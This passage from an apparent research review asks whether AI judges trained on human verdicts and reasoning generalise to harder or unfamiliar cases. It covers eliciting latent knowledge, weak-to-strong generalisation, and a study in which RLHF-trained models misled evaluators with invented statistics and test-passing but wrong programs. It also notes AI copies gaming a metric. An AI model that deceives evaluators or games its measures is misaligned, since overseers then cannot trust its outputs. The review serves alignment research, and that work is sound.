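The reach premise holds only if reasoning learned from records still works on cases nobody judged. Some of these cases involve a new subject, as when a judge trained on mathematics has to assess chemistry. Others involve harder problems of the same kind, such as olympiad proofs after school exercises. The most worrying cases contain faults that the annotators would have missed even if they had looked. These are the hardest to study, because researchers can't count faults they don't know about.

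### New subjects and new datasets

The evidence on new subjects is mixed. The reward model trained on PRM800K's math labels did well on chemistry and physics exams, but the Qwen team's judge hardly improved at giving the same reasons as people when judging creative writing.

Reward models can lose accuracy even when only the dataset changes. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models on one preference dataset, such as HelpSteer3, and used them to label more pairs for training larger ones. They then tested the larger models on other datasets about the same quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness. With ordinary training, the larger models fell short of the ceiling (what models of that size achieve with the original labels) by an average of 1.0 points on the familiar dataset and 6.4 points on unfamiliar ones. The small models' labels caused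 only 1.2 of those 6.4 points, and the rest would have remained with the original labels.

The datasets differ in questions, writing style and annotation rules, so the experiment doesn't show which difference causes the drop in performance. Le and colleagues reduced the drop by penalising the larger model when its internal representations moved far from where they started. This helped in most comparisons, but one model that slightly beat its small teacher on the familiar dataset still did 2.6 points worse than the teacher on an unfamiliar one. A developer who tested the judge only on held-out pairs from its own dataset would not have noticed this problem.

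### Harder problems of the same kind

There is good reason to expect judges to cope with harder problems. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, and each step in solving a hard problem may be no harder than the steps in solving an easy one.

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested whether judgment learned on easier problems extends to harder ones, using the MATH dataset, which has five levels of difficulty. They trained solvers and process reward models on levels 1 to 3, using PRM800K's human step labels in some experiments. The models got no human solutions, answers or labels for levels 4 and 5. The researchers then used the reward models to weight the votes among a solver's many answers to each problem. Weighted voting did better than ordinary majority voting, especially on the hard problems.

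The results were weaker when Sun and colleagues used a reward model to train a solver. Their best 7-billion-parameter solver got 34.0% of the test problems right, compared with 33.0% for an earlier model trained on all levels. On the roughly 260 hard problems in the test, the solver scored 14.9% before reinforcement learning, 15.3% after training that rewarded right answers to easy problems, and 16.0% after training that also used the reward model and the hard questions. The last two scores are about two problems apart, so the solver may have learned almost nothing about hard problems from the reward model.

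The gain was clearer in programming. A reward model trained only on introductory problems chose among 16 programs for each harder problem. With this selection, the larger solver produced fully correct programs for 10.7% of interview-level problems, up from 6.0% when it gave its single most probable answer.

Later studies have mostly tested solvers, and their results are less encouraging. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a model trained on level 1 problems got 97.5% right at level 1 and 32.5% at level 5. Any model would do somewhat worse on the harder problems, but models trained on levels 4 and 5 did better at every level. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) measured difficulty by model performance instead of human opinion, and found only limited transfer from easy to hard problems or the reverse.

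A change of form may be a bigger obstacle than a change of difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training on easy cases usually helped with harder ones in the same form, except with plain supervised fine-tuning. When the same procedure appeared in a different form, training barely helped or even hurt performance until the researchers introduced a two-stage training programme.

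All these experiments use problems with known answers. They can show that a judge works on problems harder than those in its training data, but not that it finds faults people would miss.

### Two judges with the same training score

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain why training data may not determine what a judge does when people are wrong. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond and can predict what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, including swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera. The developers add a component that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there, and they train this component on simple cases where people can see what happened.

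The component might learn to translate what the system has worked out into an answer, or it might learn to predict what a person would conclude from the video. Both strategies give the right answer in every simple case, so they get the same training score. Their answers differ only when someone has made the video misleading, which is when the developers most need the answer.

The same ambiguity arises for a judge trained on people's verdicts. It could become a truth reporter, which gives the verdict that its own knowledge supports, or an annotator-predictor, which gives the verdict an annotator would give. Suppose the judge checks programs meant to identify leap years. Annotators test each program on a few recent years. They don't know that a century year, such as 2100, is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400.

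| Program's rule | Annotator | Truth reporter | Annotator-predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full, correct rule | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Every even year is a leap year | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Every year divisible by four is a leap year | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |

If the training data contain 1,000 programs like the first two, both judges match all 1,000 verdicts. Collecting another 1,000 such programs wouldn't distinguish them. The judges disagree only about the third program, which is wrong about 2100. Testing it on the year 2000 wouldn't reveal the error, because 2000 is divisible by 400.

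Now suppose that ten of the 1,000 training programs contain the century error and that the annotators accepted them. The truth reporter's answers differ from the labels on those ten programs, while the annotator-predictor's answers match every label. Training therefore favours the annotator-predictor, even though 99% of the labels are right.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved formal versions of both points in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). If, during training, the evaluator makes mistakes that a model can learn to predict, any model that earns the highest possible reward under all conditions must predict the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make them elsewhere, a training method that has no preference among equally capable models may still produce a model that predicts the evaluator.

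The second theorem proves only that this could happen, not how likely it is. Real training methods favor some solutions over others, often simpler ones. An annotator-predictor needs a model of how people think, while a truth reporter only has to put its own knowledge into words, which might be simpler. Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing complexity to encourage truth reporting, but objected that putting the model's knowledge into words could become very complicated if its concepts were far from human ones. They wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected a proposal if they found one plausible counterexample. A method they rejected could still work for many practical judges.

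Other remedies have had similar problems. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward answers that vary more with the system's internal state, since an annotator-predictor's answers depend only on what a person would see. But a model could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories a person would find plausible.

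### Whether written reasons narrow the choice

A record of reasoning contains more than a verdict, but it may still not determine which judge the model becomes. For the third leap-year program, an annotator might write, "I tried 2023, 2024 and 2026, and the program was right each time."

The best argument for such records is that they show a method and a standard. The method is to test different years and compare the results with the calendar, and the standard is that the program should be right every time. A model that learns both could apply them more thoroughly than the annotator did, for example by testing 2100. The annotator's reason also shows what they didn't test, so a developer can recheck the verdict and remove some of the mistakes that favour an annotator-predictor.

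*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) offers some evidence for training on reasoning as well as answers, but not for using people's reasoning in particular. The researchers trained models with few examples, noisy rewards or rewards that didn't depend on correct answers. Some models soon got high rewards, but their reasoning didn't support their answers, and they did poorly on new problems. Fixing this required supervised fine-tuning on explicit reasoning beforehand.

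The opposing argument is that written reasons also reveal more about the annotator. A model that learns to copy them learns which years people tend to try and when they stop. Suppose a program treats every even year as a leap year. The annotator and the truth reporter both reject it, but the annotator mentions only 2026, while the truth reporter also mentions 2100. Supervised fine-tuning would penalise the truth reporter for the extra point even though its verdict is right. RM-NLHF could do the same, since it also penalises extra main arguments. Written reasons can therefore distinguish the two judges when their verdicts agree, but the training may then favour the wrong one.

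The opposing argument seems stronger when the record comes from an ordinary annotator who knows less than the model. Records from someone with inside knowledge are more useful. Christiano and colleagues suggest having one person operate the diamond's security system and try to fool a second person, then using the operator's account as the label. OpenAI's contractors similarly planted bugs for CriticGPT. A model that predicts what an ordinary reviewer would notice gets these cases wrong, so training would no longer favour it.

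The model could instead learn to predict what a very well-informed person would notice after checking everything people know how to check. A model that did this would miss faults that depend on facts no person understands, so it wouldn't solve the problem Christiano and colleagues set themselves. But it would still be much better than a judge that misses whatever an ordinary annotator misses.

### Strong models trained by weak ones

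OpenAI studied a version of the problem that allows measurement. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human annotator with a small language model. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels. Their main measure was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

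share recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong model with correct labels − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 62% and the strong model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered 2 points of the 20-point gap, or 10%. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. Students did much worse at predicting the preferences used to train ChatGPT's reward models, usually recovering about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This result is the most relevant here because predicting preferences is the only one of the tasks that is an oversight model's job.

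The students did learn some of their supervisors' mistakes. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as training continued, which suggests that it was starting to fit the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, this kind of training should produce perfect imitation of the supervisor. Collecting more records from the same annotators could therefore make a judge worse at finding what those annotators miss.

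One remedy rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the typical share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For reward modelling, the researchers first trained the student to reproduce the conversations without any preferences. Combined with stopping training at the best moment, this recovered about 30–40%, but finding that moment required the correct labels.

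Burns and colleagues also explain why their results may be too optimistic. Language models are trained on a huge amount of human writing, so they may imitate people's mistakes more easily than a small model's. The strong models' training data probably also included examples of people performing similar tasks, and knowledge that no person has may be harder to draw out. The first concern is especially serious for written records because they give a model even more examples of how annotators think.

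Theoretical work since then supports the idea but relies on strong assumptions. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses a student that learns a reward from a weak model and already has relevant knowledge from earlier training. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the main limits to the weak model's own errors and to training the student too long on its labels. In practice, the larger student reward model can also end up less accurate than its small teacher, even on the familiar dataset. This happened in three of the twelve combinations of model family and dataset that Le and colleagues tested with ordinary training.

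Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported a much larger gain in April 2026. Two researchers spent seven days improving earlier methods on small Qwen models and recovered 23% of the gap on a chat dataset. Nine copies of Claude then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 97%. The copies also gamed the measure in ways Anthropic had not anticipated. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the gains vanished in production, so the 97% probably reflects those models and that dataset more than supervision in general.

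*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use differences between evaluators by training the model on evaluations of varying quality, each labeled with how good it is. In deployment, developers ask the model to meet the standard of an ideal evaluator. Annotation projects could supply suitable data by recording whether each annotator had search tools or enough time. But every example would still come from a real evaluator, so the model might treat "ideal" as meaning an unusually careful person who misses the same things as everyone else.

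### Models that learned to convince people

Burns and colleagues' weak supervisors labelled fixed examples, but a model's answers can change during training to suit its judge. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects human evaluators. One model, first trained to imitate arguments from the human debates that Michael and colleagues collected, answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Another wrote programs.

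Wen and colleagues trained these models with three rewards. The first came from a reward model trained on the judgments of people who evaluated arguments without time limits. The second came from a reward model trained on general preferences between chatbot answers. The third was for programs that passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how people checked code in a pilot study.

The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to evaluate the model's answers from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per question and the students had ten. The table shows how often they approved wrong answers, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

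| Task and reward | Change in overall approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models became barely more accurate, but people approved more of their answers. When the reward was based on judgments of arguments, evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers to each question.

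The evaluators put in no less effort after the model was trained. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Those programs were harder to read, so people relied more on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. In one case, a program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. A program the model wrote for the same problem before training had passed 58.3%, but people could easily see its mistake.

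The models were small and are now old, and three minutes is very little time for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word pieces). More time or better tools would probably have helped. But when Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the problem came from the rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

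### How a judge inherits the mistake

One of Wen's questions was about the effects of redirecting money to open-access journals. The trained model defended the wrong answer with invented statistics, and an evaluator wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The comment is a deliberation record, and it may be honest, because the statistics probably did convince the evaluator.

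A judge trained only on the evaluator's verdict would learn to accept the answer. Supervised fine-tuning on the evaluator's reason would also teach it to cite invented statistics as evidence. Rewarding the judge for matching people's reasons wouldn't help either. If it detected the invented statistics and rejected the answer, it would get no reward, because its verdict would differ from the evaluator's. Training the next model with this judge would then reward that model for inventing more statistics.

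Hiring more annotators can make this worse. Suppose three people judge each wrong answer independently, each with the same chance of approving it. At the 41% approval rate Wen found before training, the majority would approve about 37% of wrong answers. At the 65.1% rate found after training, it would approve about 72%. Majority voting makes the more common verdict even more common, and after training that verdict was wrong. Letting people read a debate first might help, although the people in Carro's study may have done no better than chance even after reading one.

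Developers can test a judge for this problem if they have wrong answers that fooled people and a reliable way to establish the truth. Wen's passages are suitable because several people had worked out the right answers without a time limit. A judge that reports the truth would reject the convincing wrong answers, while one that predicts annotators' verdicts would accept them. The developer would have to keep these cases out of the training data, or the judge could learn to recognise this particular kind of deception. The test can't cover faults that nobody has found yet.
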